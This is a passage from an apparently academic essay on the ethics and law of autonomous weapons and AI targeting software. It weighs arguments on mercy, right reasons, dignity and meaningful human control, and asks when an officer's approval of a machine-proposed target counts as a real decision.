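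Their process objection is that fixing the decision in advance removes choice. As long as a person can still refuse to shoot, neither soldier's fate is settled, and they regard this openness as part of human dignity. They would value a reprieve given for any reason, even "sheer whim". This is hard to accept, because if a gunner spares one man on a whim and kills the next on another, it's not clear that he has respected either. The target also seldom knows who or what is aiming at him, so he can hardly draw hope from the gunner's freedom.

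Orwell's story supports a better version of the argument. He recognised his reason not to shoot only when he saw the man, and an order written in advance would not have covered a soldier holding up his trousers. Alex Leveringhaus, another philosopher whom Shany and Shereshevsky discuss, stresses that a human about to fire can still depart from the plan. This freedom is valuable because it lets a person respond to reasons that nobody listed beforehand.

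This still does not give the target a right to mercy. Many countries let a president or monarch pardon prisoners, though no prisoner is entitled to a pardon. Abolishing pardons would make a legal system harsher, and citizens could reasonably oppose it, but it would not deprive a justly sentenced prisoner of anything the state owed him. The loss of battlefield mercy seems similar, so it is a good reason for a society to keep people involved in the decision to kill, but a poor basis for calling each machine killing unlawful.

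Suppose the man on the road is an enemy soldier who puts down his launcher and kneels to wash in a ditch. A pilot watching him may lawfully fire, but she may also let him go, or follow him in case he leads her to the rest of the rocket team. A munition programmed to detect enemy soldiers would dive on him. One programmed to detect a long object at shoulder height would not attack while he washed, because he no longer fits its profile, but would attack when he picked the launcher up again.

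Shany and Shereshevsky think their objection to fixing a decision to kill in advance mostly does not apply to decision-support systems, because the operator can still decline to attack, and they consider even a constrained choice sufficient. They are right about a crew that sees the target washing. But an officer who approves the target from a file sees a score and a location, and will find no reason for mercy in the file unless someone has recorded one.

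### Soldiers who follow orders

Soldiers also act under rules that other people made earlier. MacIntosh (2017) argues that deploying a robot is ethically not much different from deploying a soldier. In both cases, the commander delegates the work to an agent she does not then directly control.

Bassok (2020), in *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, charges Lieblich and Benvenisti with failing to understand what an order is. The point of an order is that the recipient does not have to weigh the matter again. A soldier must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but he does not need the methods of administrative law to recognise one. If lawyers checked every order beforehand, Lieblich and Benvenisti would have to say that soldiers and autonomous weapons no longer differed. Bassok thinks the difference is emotion and would remain, because a soldier may be horrified by an order that the lawyers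 have approved.

This defeats the idea that every private must decide afresh whether each attack is worthwhile. But most orders still leave the soldier something to decide. An order to hold the road does not settle whether to shoot a particular man on it now, and a sentry told to fire at anyone who comes round the bend must still hold his fire if the man has his hands up. He can also hesitate, or radio back, when he sees something his officer did not expect. His orders are like the ministry's policy, firm but open to exceptions. Training soldiers never to make exceptions would make them more like MacIntosh's robots, but that would be a fault in the training.

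### The commander who launches the weapon

Defenders of autonomous weapons also say that people exercise discretion earlier, when programmers write the rules and a commander decides to launch. Lieblich answers that a weapon whose behavior the commander can foresee exactly is too simple to apply the law's complex standards. If the weapon is sophisticated enough to apply them, Lieblich argues, she probably cannot foresee what it will do, so she has not really decided.

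This dilemma doesn't arise for the Harpy, because recognising a military radar requires no complex standard. Lieblich's reply works much better for weapons aimed at people among civilians, because any profile simple enough for the commander to foresee what it will match would also match villagers.

A designer might instead program the weapon to hold its fire in complex situations. Lieblich objects that recognising complexity also takes discretion. He is only partly right, since a weapon could hold its fire on weak matches without any deep understanding, and that would save some people. It would not have saved Orwell's man, though, because he was in full view and clearly an enemy soldier, and so would have been a strong match.

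*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the most developed recent account of what a commander's discretion could amount to. An opaque system is one whose users cannot see how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. Wood and Rebera argue that good judgement is a trained ability to see what matters in a situation, and that it cannot be reduced to rules. A targeting system might correctly identify a lawful target but miss whatever makes it questionable to shoot him, as in the naked soldier cases. But they think a commander can apply the same judgement to the system and learn its abilities and limits, much as a handler gets to know an animal.

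A commander must first decide whether to use the system at all, and Wood and Rebera think that, other things being equal, she should not. The main exception is when there are more threats than people can assess. They imagine a commander who can cope with the threats she faces, but could not if the enemy opened another front or began sabotage behind her lines. She might then let software analyse surveillance, launch interceptors when fixed triggers are met, or take over the whole targeting process for a narrow class of targets such as incoming missiles and drones. The less she understands the system, the more she should limit where and for how long it operates. If she lacks even a minimal understanding of it, she should not use it.

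This is a good reply to anyone who wants a human decision in every case. A commander who makes hundreds of decisions herself may make the last of them badly, and choosing which ones to hand over is also a use of discretion. But the argument relies on commanders recognising when their judgement is getting worse. Wood and Rebera offer no experimental test of whether they can, and exhaustion may impair that ability too. Their examples are also most convincing for missile defence, because a closer look at an incoming missile would give nobody a reason to spare it. A commander's discretion at launch is enough when nothing she could learn about the individual target would change her mind, which is seldom true when the target is a person.

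### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, regards fixed rules as an advantage because they do not change when someone panics or wants revenge. He proposes an "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. This software sits between a robot's targeting system and its weapon, and checks each proposed shot against coded versions of the law of war and the robot's orders. The robot may fire only if no rule forbids the shot and its orders require it. Anderson and Waxman cited Arkin's work in 2017 as theoretical research, at a time when no weapon could assess whether someone was a civilian.

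Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, adds that no exercise can prepare soldiers for a real fear of death. He also argues that the law of war already has a "machine logic". A soldier surrenders by raising his hands or waving a white flag, whatever he intends privately. Most of the rules depend on such visible signs, which is why soldiers can follow them. Heller concedes that some cases, such as two boys playing with toy guns, need human judgement. He would allow an autonomous weapon only where the state can show that the weapon obeys the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same kind of fighting.

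Arkin and Heller are right that discretion can be dangerous, since a soldier can use it to shoot a surrendering man in revenge. But their argument supports fixing the prohibitions in advance, and an army can do that without fixing the decision to attack. It could let the governor veto a human gunner's shots, so that his weapon would not fire at anyone with raised hands, and leave him free to spare anyone else. His discretion could then only reduce the number of people attacked. This arrangement has drawbacks, because the governor might block a shot that would have saved the gunner's life, and waiting for a human takes time. Those drawbacks may sometimes justify removing the gunner, but the danger that he will act from panic or revenge does not, if the governor can already control it.

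### Shells, missiles and mines

Armies have long used weapons that are fired or set before anyone knows who will die, so a rule against deciding in advance to kill might prohibit much of ordinary warfare.

Lieblich answers that a shell lands so soon after the gunners fire that circumstances will hardly ever have changed. Suppose, for illustration, that in any hour there is a 2 per cent chance that villagers return to an empty road. The chance that they return during a shell's one-minute flight is about 0.03 per cent, compared with 4 per cent over the two hours that a munition might circle, 38 per cent over a day and 97 per cent over a week.

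However, the reply does not help when the concern is respect for the individual. Gunners who shell a trench have not considered anyone in it individually, however short the shell's flight, and neither has a crew that bombs a barracks. Hardly anyone thinks this is unlawful in itself, so present law cannot give each soldier a right to have his own case considered.

Homing missiles are easier to justify, because a person has normally chosen the particular target. The decision to hit it then stays fixed, usually for no more than a few minutes. This justification fails if the missile can switch to a target that nobody chose.

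| Weapon | What the user fixes | How long the decision stays fixed | Area covered | Whether the user can call it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | A place | Usually a minute or two at most | A patch of ground | No |
| Homing missile | A particular target | Seconds to minutes | The target and its surroundings | Sometimes |
| Loitering munition without a radio link | A description | Two hours in the example of the road | The whole strip of road | No |
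| Loitering munition under supervision | A description | Until the supervisor intervenes | The whole strip of road | Yes, if she is watching |
| Anti-personnel mine | A place, for whoever comes | Often years | A few paces around each mine | Only by clearing it |

A munition that searches for five minutes above a trench that a drone has just filmed is closer to a shell than to a mine. One that searches a village road for two hours leaves far more time for circumstances to change, and may attack people whom nobody had seen at launch. The Geneva Academy recommends limiting every attack in space and time so that people can recognise changed circumstances and adjust. Being able to recall a weapon is at least as important, because a supervisor who sees the man washing can respond to something she didn't expect. Lieblich himself doubts that a weapon is autonomous at all if people can adjust it until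 the last minute. The American directive counts such weapons as autonomous, but his argument has little force against them as long as the supervisor really can intervene.

He says that comparing autonomous weapons with landmines exposes what is wrong with mines and does not excuse the weapons. The 1997 Ottawa Convention gives him some support. It bans mines that explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact, but allows a similar charge that a soldier watches and sets off himself. It also bans mines that destroy themselves after a set time, so its parties did not think that a short life alone made these mines acceptable.

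But the campaign for the ban was mostly about the results of using mines, above all the maiming of farmers and children years after the fighting had ended. The convention does not cover anti-vehicle mines, which also explode without anyone deciding to attack a particular victim. If existing law prohibited fixing a decision to kill in advance, states would have had less need of a new treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined the convention, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving. The ban shows that states can agree to outlaw weapons triggered by a person's presence, but it does not show that they have outlawed all such weapons.

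Lieblich thinks sophisticated weapons carry a danger that mines do not, because a reasonable commander may leave the judging to a weapon that seems able to judge for itself. She knows that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, and she limits its use accordingly. Officers who use software that only proposes targets face the same temptation to leave the judging to the machine.

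## Killing for reasons and respect for the person targeted

Most of Lieblich's complaint would not apply to an autonomous weapon that used discretion as well as a good officer, but some philosophers would still object to it. They hold that a killing can be wrong because of the killer's reasons or attitude to the person killed, even if nobody could fault the choice of target. On these views, a loitering munition can't kill anyone in the right way because it has no reasons or attitudes.

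### The argument from right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser went looking for an objection to autonomous weapons that no advance in engineering could remove. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a critical commentary on their paper, they also wanted an objection that would not count equally against driverless cars. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

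1. Whoever decides to kill someone in war should do it for the right reasons, such as the fact that he is a fighter who threatens others.
2. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill.
3. Acting for a reason takes mental states such as beliefs and desires.
4. An autonomous weapon has no mental states.
5. So an autonomous weapon cannot kill for the right reasons, and there is a serious moral objection to letting it decide.

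They do not treat the objection as absolute. It could give way if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

The demand for right reasons comes from the just war tradition, a body of thought about when and how people may fight. It requires a government to go to war with the right intention, and Augustine and Aquinas also cared about the individual soldier's intentions. A related doctrine permits a bomber crew, within limits, to carry out a raid that they foresee will kill civilians, but not to aim at those deaths. Two raids that kill the same people can therefore differ morally if the crews had different purposes.

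The munition illustrates the claim about mental states most clearly. It dives because its sensor readings fell inside the profile, but it doesn't believe anything about the man below it or take anything to count in favour of killing him. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, add that beliefs and desires probably require consciousness. It is safe to say that today's loitering munitions lack both, but a philosopher who thinks that a belief is whatever plays the right part in guiding behaviour would not accept that every future machine must lack beliefs.

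### Whether moral judgement can be written as rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser separately argue that no robot can exercise moral judgement. Programmers build a robot out of explicit instructions, so it could exercise moral judgement only if somebody could write that judgement down as a complete set of rules, which they think nobody can do.

Several philosophers agree that good moral judgement cannot be reduced to a set of rules. John McDowell argued in 1979 that mechanically applying any moral code, however subtle, would sometimes strike us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy thinks that good moral judgement responds to each case without using general principles. Others accept principles but say that applying them already requires judgement. Orwell's soldier illustrates the difficulty. An army could add a rule against shooting men who are holding up their trousers, but it would not cover similar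 cases, such as a man chasing his hat.

The premise about programming has become less plausible. Philosophical Disquisitions objected in 2015 that a machine-learning program can infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases, so nobody has to write them down. Engineers now build most AI this way. A program trained on thousands of cases in which thoughtful people held their fire might also spare the man chasing his hat, even if none of the cases involved hats.

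Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say that they are describing what is possible in principle, so their claim, if true, applies to every future machine. But it could be false, because it depends on deeply uncertain views about morality and the mind. They also concede a bare possibility that a machine could one day reproduce human moral judgement.

Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) gives a version of the objection that is harder to answer by pointing to programs that learn from examples. He argues that ethics is about what actions mean. A set of rules might correctly separate murder from other killing but would not capture why murder is a great evil, which he thinks people understand only through a network of moral and emotional responses. On this view, a program that always gave the right verdict would still not understand what was at stake. That may be true, but the complaint is now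 that the program doesn't make its judgements for the right reasons, not that it judges wrongly, so this version depends on the main argument.

A machine with no moral judgement might still attack the wrong person less often than a human soldier would. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that machines might make fewer empirical mistakes, such as taking a drainpipe for a launcher, and fewer practical ones, such as firing too late. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier who has sound moral judgement but is slow and poor at finding the right targets, so 20 per cent of the targets he selects are people he should not attack. The figure for a hypothetical weapon without moral judgement is 5 per cent.

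Sparrow distrusts comparisons of this kind, arguing that an army can't justify negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that others typically kill three. He is right that other people's failures are no excuse, but an army that has to use either the soldier or the weapon is not making an excuse when it picks the one that makes fewer mistakes. It would need a very good reason to choose the soldier and accept 15 more mistakes. Whether the soldier's reasons for acting justify those mistakes depends on how much it matters that people kill for the right reasons.

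### A soldier who kills out of hatred

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser try to show that it matters a great deal whether someone kills for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who has long wanted to kill members of a certain ethnic group. A war gives him the chance, so he enlists, obeys every rule and kills only enemy soldiers. They also imagine a sociopath who follows his orders perfectly but is indifferent to moral reasons. Most people would be reluctant to send either man to war, and the three philosophers think an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath.

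Suppose the pilot watching the road is a racist of this kind. She sees, correctly, that the man is an enemy fighter carrying a launcher to a firing position, and she kills him with pleasure. If her commander had learned of her hatred a minute before the strike, he would have had good reason to take her off duty the next day, but he would not have called off the strike and let the rocket hit the village.

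*Deploying Racist Soldiers* (2018) offers the explanation that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser mistake what makes an agent good for what makes an act good. The pilot is a worse person than a colleague who would have fired with regret, but she has done to the man what that colleague would have done. Our reluctance to employ her is also partly a worry about results, because someone who hates the people on the road may mistake a drainpipe for a launcher.

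This goes a little too far, because acting for a bad reason can wrong someone who has no other complaint. A policeman who stops only black drivers wrongs them, even if every one of them was speeding and deserves a fine, because they can object to why he picked them. Similarly, if the pilot let other fighters go home and killed only those from the group she hated, the men she killed would have a valid complaint even though they were lawful targets.

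But a speed camera fines the same drivers and has no reasons. Few people think it wrongs those drivers, and many would say it treats them more fairly than the policeman does. Killing is far more serious than fining, so an army needs much stronger grounds for it, but this does not show that the device itself must have the reasons.

Skerker and colleagues admit that the objection "cuts both ways", since a weapon that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, they say, a concern about motives would favour replacing them. This is a considerable concession, because two of them, Purves and Jenkins, wrote the original argument. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further, arguing that if reasons were all that mattered, it would be better to use weapons that can't act for the wrong reasons than soldiers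 who will only probably act for the right ones. Only ideal soldiers would be preferable.

That conclusion depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason. Suppose a killing for the right reasons is no fault, a killing for the wrong reasons is a fault of size *w*, and a killing for no reason is a fault of size *n*. If a share *p* of soldiers' killings are for the wrong reasons, soldiers do better than the weapon whenever *n* is greater than *p* × *w*. For example, if soldiers kill out of hatred one time in ten, they do better as long as killing for no reason is more than a tenth as bad as killing out of hatred. The weapon does better only if soldiers often kill out of hatred, or if killing for no reason is hardly a fault.

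The example of the sociopath doesn't quite show, as it is meant to, that the lack of a reason is far from harmless. People find the sociopath disturbing because he is a human being, so they expect another person's death to mean something to him, and because they wonder what he will do when nobody is watching. Nobody expects a munition to feel anything. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser add that an army can't screen out every sociopath, but that sending large numbers of them to fight as a matter of policy would be much worse, and they think the same of sending machines. This is more plausible, but it is a criticism of the people who adopt the policy, and those people do have reasons.

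In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Simpson (2024) also considers the argument unsound, even though it allows that the weapons might decide as well as people do.

### Whether the commander's reasons are enough

The commander who launched the munition wanted to stop rocket teams from shelling the village, and she believed that anyone who fitted the profile would be an enemy fighter. If the munition is only her means of killing, her reasons are the reasons for the killing, and they may well be the right ones.

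Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would answer that the weapon, not she, chooses who dies. They accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would be open to an objection that an ordinary mine escapes, because only the first chooses its victims. They allow that such a mine would still be a moral improvement in sparing civilians.

Their argument equivocates on the word "decides". It makes sense to demand reasons from a weapon only if it decides as a person does. But if it has no beliefs, desires or understanding, it decides only as a thermostat decides to turn on the heating, and nobody asks for a thermostat's reasons. If a weapon did decide as a person does, it would presumably have reasons, perhaps good ones.

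However, the commander's reasons do not always apply to everyone she kills. She launched the munition to kill fighters. If it kills a villager with a drainpipe, that reason did not apply to him, and she had no other reason to kill him. The reply therefore works only if she has good grounds at launch for thinking that whoever the weapon kills will be a lawful target. This is close to what the ICRC says the law requires of her.

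### What Sparrow takes from Nagel

In 1972 the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *War and Massacre* that the limits on fighting come from what people owe each other even as enemies. Whatever someone intentionally does to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject", and he should be able to recognise himself as its object. Nagel thought killing in war could meet this condition. A soldier who shoots at a man firing a machine gun is responding to what the man is doing, whereas an army that bombs the man's family to break his will to fight is using them to put pressure on him.

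Sparrow applies this to the rules about whom an army may attack. Someone who asks whether the man on the road is a civilian, and so has a right not to be attacked, already acknowledges him as a person. When an autonomous weapon selects the man, nobody has asked that question, and in some fundamental sense, Sparrow writes, "there is no one who decides" whether he should live or die.

But the officer who launches the weapon does make a decision, as Sparrow himself points out. An officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates seldom knows who is there. If she can respect the people her missile kills, it is unclear why an officer who launches an autonomous weapon cannot. One answer Sparrow considers is that the weapon's own agency comes between the officer and the people it kills. The more its makers praise it for making complex decisions without human help, the harder it is to believe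 that it merely carries out her intention. He does not rely on this answer, because at least some of the weapons then in early development seemed likely to have no agency at all. Skerker and colleagues doubt that anything less than a full moral agent could come between the officer and the target, and a full moral agent could itself acknowledge the target.

Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but people widely regard it as a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. What counts as mutilation depends partly on shared understandings, which can change. Sparrow cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to robots licensed to kill, and takes this to mean that most people already see sending a robot to kill as profoundly disrespectful. On this view, the officer does have a relationship with the people her weapon kills,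 but a disrespectful one.

This also lets him answer a common defence of autonomous weapons, that the target dies from the same Hellfire missile whether a pilot or a program fires it. If the weapon is the officer's means of killing, her means is the whole machine and not just the missile, so people may find the machine itself disrespectful.

Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes his case "much weaker than critics might prefer". The survey may not support him, since people who dislike killer robots may simply expect them to hit the wrong targets, which would be an outcome objection. The convention could also fade, as Anderson and Waxman expect. Skerker and colleagues point out that other methods of war that people call evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, and autonomous weapons need not. They add that a weapon that spared every civilian might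 suit Nagel's principles better than existing ones do, because an army using it would not get at enemy fighters by killing civilians on their side.

Convention is a better basis for a treaty than for calling such killings wrong today. Sparrow compares the campaign for a ban with earlier campaigns against chemical weapons and cluster munitions, though he finds it unsettling that a law could help make a weapon evil in itself. This is less strange if the treaty also helps create the convention. Once most states had agreed that no machine may select people as targets, an army that used one to do so would be treating its enemies in a way that both sides had called degrading.

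### A bargain between soldiers

Skerker and colleagues agree with Sparrow that something is missing when a machine kills, but think he has not identified what makes this wrong. Their account starts from the doctrine that soldiers on both sides may kill each other, whichever side has the better cause. They model this as a "martial contract" in which a soldier gives up his right not to be attacked, but only to agents who can understand what it means to take his life. Machines can't understand this, they argue, because they have no projects of their own and no sense of their own mortality. Nobody can transfer a permission to something that can't hold it, so an officer who sends an autonomous weapon breaks the contract with the soldier it kills.

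The contract explains why even a lawful target might have a complaint, and why he might have none against the pilot who hates him, since she can understand what she is doing.

But no soldier signed such a contract, and people who disagree about autonomous weapons will disagree about its terms. A soldier might rather face a machine that reliably recognised surrender than a frightened conscript who did not. The account also covers only volunteers, and conscripts would need a more complicated argument. The officer transfers her permission only if the weapon is more than a tool, so the account has the same difficulty with "decides" as the argument from right reasons. Skerker and colleagues mainly want to explain why so many people find killing by machine grotesque, and they do not expect to convince readers who doubt the doctrine behind the contract.

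### Death by algorithm

Lawyers more often express the concern about respect as a claim about dignity. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns asks whether machines can target properly and, if they can, whether they should. To answer the first question, he suggests a kind of Turing test in which experts compare the results of human and machine targeting and try to tell which is which. A machine that consistently did at least as well as people would be capable of proper targeting.

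Heyns would still not let such a machine kill on its own. A drone pilot is physically absent from the battlefield, but the user of an autonomous weapon is "psychologically" absent too, because nobody decides at the time to direct force at this particular person. Heyns calls the result "death by algorithm". He objects that the system treats the person as one more instance of a target, and that nobody has properly considered whether that person should die.

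Dignity already has a place in the law of war. The Geneva Conventions forbid outrages upon personal dignity even in civil wars, and Heyns also draws on the African human rights system, which attaches particular importance to a dignified life. But the Geneva rule protects prisoners, the wounded and others not taking part in the fighting. It does not govern how an attacker thinks about an enemy who is still fighting. Extending the rule to such enemies would also protect conscripts asleep in barracks, because nobody considers them individually either.

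Heyns accepts some autonomy in weapons if they remain under "meaningful human control", where people are the real decision makers and somebody can answer for what goes wrong. This makes his position more practical, but it also changes what he is asking for. A commander could keep tight control of a munition, limit it to a trench line for five minutes and answer for the results without ever thinking about the individual it kills. If Heyns would accept that attack, he is asking for human control of attacks rather than consideration of each person.

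He also worries that if machines may kill, it will be hard to say why they should not make nearly every other decision, including those of courts. This is a reason for caution, but a society can let machines make some decisions and not others. For example, a state might let software intercept missiles and still insist on human judges.

Campaigners for a ban have broadened the complaint with the term "digital dehumanisation", by which they mean reducing people to data and then using it to make decisions that harm them. The term covers unfair policing and refused welfare benefits as well as drone strikes. Its breadth helps the campaign find allies but makes the argument harder to assess, because every army turns people into data. Map references, casualty estimates and hospital waiting lists all do this without degrading anyone. The treatment seems to become degrading when nobody will look beyond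 the data, so that no other fact about the person could make a difference. That can happen as easily when an officer approves names from a list as when a munition selects its target.

In 2023 Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz compared autonomous weapons with past systematic killing. Supporters of these weapons, such as Arkin, say that machines will kill without fear or rage. Renic and Schwarz answer that some of the worst killing in history was also dispassionate, because people carried it out by routine and procedure. They argue that such systems encourage people to value their victims less and weaken the moral agency of those who kill, and that autonomous weapons may do the same or worse.

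The comparison is limited because the victims of most historical massacres were people whom nobody had any right to kill, and their murder would have been just as wrong if the killers had been angry. But it shows that taking emotion out of killing does not make it safe. It also gives us reason to expect that if a system makes killing routine, the people who run it will start to treat each target as worth less of their time.

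The officer who told Abraham that junior militants were not worth much checking showed something like this attitude. The remark is evidence about software that proposes targets, not about autonomous weapons, and it isn't conclusive even about that software, because a shortage of analysts could have produced the same attitude without it. Insofar as Renic and Schwarz fear that armies will lose their restraint and kill more people, they are making an outcome objection.

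### Whether dignity singles out machines

Dieter Birnbacher and Ariadna Pop doubt that an appeal to dignity can distinguish autonomous weapons from other weapons. Their doubt is reasonable, because gunners who shell a trench do not consider the soldiers in it individually either. Critics who appeal to dignity therefore have to explain why using a program makes a moral difference.

Amanda Sharkey, who has examined the dignity arguments, advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to base their case on dignity. People use the word to mean very different things. In debates about assisted dying, for example, both supporters and opponents appeal to it. A diplomat who thinks that autonomous weapons kill the wrong people, or that nobody will be held accountable for their mistakes, can say so without first defining dignity.

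Zając replied to the charge of a faulty targeting process that an enemy has a right to certain treatment, but not to be thought of in a certain way. The policeman example shows that this needs a qualification, because the black drivers can legitimately complain about why he stopped them. But their complaint is about a bad reason, and it doesn't follow that a person has a right to be thought well of, or thought about at all, by whatever fines or kills him.

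Heller says that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who looks at the enemy, feels the weight of the decision and might relent. Many soldiers are too frightened, angry or tired to do that, and others fire at targets they never see. Heller is right that human killing doesn't usually involve the respect critics attribute to it. Critics can still say that a soldier could recognise a fellow human being, as Orwell did, whereas a munition never could. But if soldiers seldom do so, using a machine deprives targets of only a small chance of mercy. An army might be able to make up for that, for instance by using a machine that is better than soldiers at recognising surrender.

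Dan Saxon argues instead that people damage their own dignity when they hand over moral reasoning about whom to kill. This harm occurs even if the target is asleep or never learns what killed him. But it can't be the target's own complaint, and it is not clear that soldiers need protection from losing such decisions, since deciding to kill does lasting harm to many of the people who have to do it. Strawser, with Mike Robillard, has argued that a society can exploit its soldiers by imposing moral choices on those who are not equipped for them, though he doesn't conclude that machines should take over. Saxon's argument is more convincing about a whole army or society than about an individual soldier, because people who never had to think about killing might stop asking whether it was justified.

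### When a person approves the target

A lawful target has a claim that somebody should have a reason for killing him and good grounds for thinking that the reason applies to him. This is narrower than a claim to a particular state of mind in whoever kills him, which the critics rightly say he lacks. The crew that bombs the barracks can satisfy the narrower claim without considering each conscript, as long as it has good evidence that the people inside are soldiers. The commander who sends a munition to search for long objects on a village road can't satisfy it, so she wrongs the people on the road even if, by luck, the munition kills only fighters.

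This is a process objection because it can hold even when the results are perfect. It is close to the legal duty to verify but gives a different reason for it. Besides preventing mistakes, checking shows that the attacker thought the person's life was worth the trouble of finding out who he was. The objection would not apply to the perfect munition, whose users have good evidence that it strikes only lawful targets. A critic of that weapon would have to rely on the convention Sparrow describes, for as long as people followed it, or on Saxon's concern for the people who no longer decide.

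The original argument from right reasons does not apply to software that only proposes a target, because the officer who approves the target has beliefs and desires and can kill for good or bad reasons. Heyns would also accept this arrangement if the officer really decides. The narrower claim does apply, however, and an officer can fail to satisfy it. If he sees a name and a high score, the score suggests that there may be reasons to kill the man in records the officer has not read, but it is not itself a reason to kill him.

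People sensibly act on evidence they have not examined themselves. A surgeon operates based on a laboratory report, but she knows what the laboratory tested and roughly how often it is wrong. An officer who knows that a man's score is high because the man gave orders to a rocket team has a reason that concerns this man. Knowing only that nine in ten people on the list are fighters does not give the officer such a reason, because that is a fact about the list as a whole.

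This difference can matter even when the odds are the same. Suppose that ten men leave a house and a pilot knows that nine are fighters and one is a cook, but not which one is the cook. If she fires at one of them at random, there is a 90 per cent chance that he is a fighter. Now suppose that a scout whose identifications are right nine times out of ten tells her that a particular man is a fighter. The chance is again 90 per cent. But the scout has looked at this man and would probably have said something else if he had been the cook, whereas the pilot who picks at random would have fired at the cook just as readily.

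A score from software falls between the two, because it depends on facts about the man, but not always on facts that would be different if he were a civilian. An old phone or a militant's nickname can raise the score whether or not he is a civilian. An officer can learn whether the score rests on such facts only by checking what raised it, which B. said he did not have to do.

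## When human approval amounts to a decision

An officer's approval shows that he agreed to a strike, but not that he decided whom to kill. He presses the same button whether he has spent an hour on a man's file or only glanced at the name. His approval is therefore not enough to support the answer that Israel and the United States both give critics of their targeting software, which is that people, not machines, decide whom to strike.

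A rough test of whether an officer decided on a strike is whether he would have refused it had the facts been different. Suppose he approves a strike on the man on the road, who is in fact a fighter. If he would also have approved a strike on a villager with the same score, the software chose the target and he confirmed it. The number of strikes he refuses doesn't show whether he is deciding, because he could judge a hundred good files and approve them all, or reject every tenth name to look conscientious without judging any of them.

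### What the person approving needs

To tell the villager from the fighter, the officer needs evidence that does more than repeat the machine's conclusion. Wood and Rebera imagine security software that flags an unarmed man as a threat. Someone reviews the footage, sees that he has no weapon, and drops the matter. The review works because the footage was accurate and the software misread it. It would not work if the data themselves were misleading. If the man on the road had bought his phone from a member of a rocket team, the location records would be accurate, but the officer could not learn from them that they showed the previous owner's movements. He would need evidence from a different source, such as an informant who knew about the sale.

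The person approving a target also needs time, and how much depends on what he has to check. A pilot can see raised hands in a second, but finding out who uses a phone may take days.

Time is of little use to an officer who doesn't know what to look for. If he doesn't know that brothers in that district often share a phone, he won't think to ask. A competent reviewer knows the law, the district, and the kinds of mistakes the software tends to make.

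The officer must also be able to refuse a strike without being penalized, even in small ways. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation to a colonel who has been demanding more targets, a tired officer will soon learn that approving is easier. The default matters too. If the strike goes ahead unless he objects within two minutes, an officer who has left his desk lets a man be killed, whereas a rule requiring his approval would spare the man.

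Human approval amounts to a decision only if the reviewer has enough information, time, expertise and authority, and none of these makes up for the lack of another. A lawyer with a full file, a week to read it and twenty years' experience decides nothing if the commander is free to ignore her. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, a paper on road traffic that borrows from the weapons debate, gives similar reasons why requiring only an operator "in the kill chain", the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it, is too loose a standard. The operator knows only what the system provides, has little time, and may be swayed by how the system presents its information.

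### Tracking and tracing

By the mid-2010s campaigners and diplomats were calling for "meaningful human control" over weapons but had no detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), drawing on a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza hold, roughly, that a person is responsible for an act if it came from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone who washes his hands because they are dirty would stop if they were clean, but someone with a compulsion might not, and so has less control over the same movement.

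The first of their two conditions is *tracking*. A system, including its people and procedures as well as the machine, must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", as quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to clinical software. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with the usual view in engineering, where control is a causal link between a controller and a device. An officer whose click releases the bomb has that link. But if no fact about the targeted man could have changed the click, the system does not track the reasons for sparing him. A munition that breaks off its attack when a man raises his hands does track one such reason, although nobody is touching the controls.

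The other condition, *tracing*, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who designed or uses it and has a proper moral understanding of it. Targeting software can easily fail this condition. The engineer who knows how the program calculates a score may know nothing about the village, the officer who knows the village may not know what the score means, and the colonel who set the threshold may know neither. Then nobody understands enough to see that the program is about to mistake a phone's new owner for its old one.

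It is less clear whose reasons a system has to track. The paper on driving systems describes tracking as responding to the reasons and intentions of the designated controllers. A list that grew whenever commanders wanted more names met that standard very well. If tracking instead means responding to relevant moral reasons, the list did worse, because as the threshold fell, being a civilian made less difference to a man's fate. Only this second reading gives the man on the road any protection, but it requires somebody to decide beforehand which moral reasons are relevant, and the theory cannot do that by itself. In war, the law provides a starting set, including whether he is a fighter and whether he has surrendered.

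Neither condition requires human approval before each strike. The perfect munition could meet both if it responded to every relevant reason and the commander who launched it understood what it would do. Software that only proposes targets could fail both, even if an officer signed every file. People who believe that a human must consider each person individually will find this account too permissive, but it does explain why the officer's signature should not satisfy them.

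### Why speed settles little

If an army strikes a thousand targets in 24 hours, it strikes one every 86 seconds on average. That rate alone does not show that nobody thought about any of them, but *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* warns that involving a person does not guarantee effective control when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond a human's.

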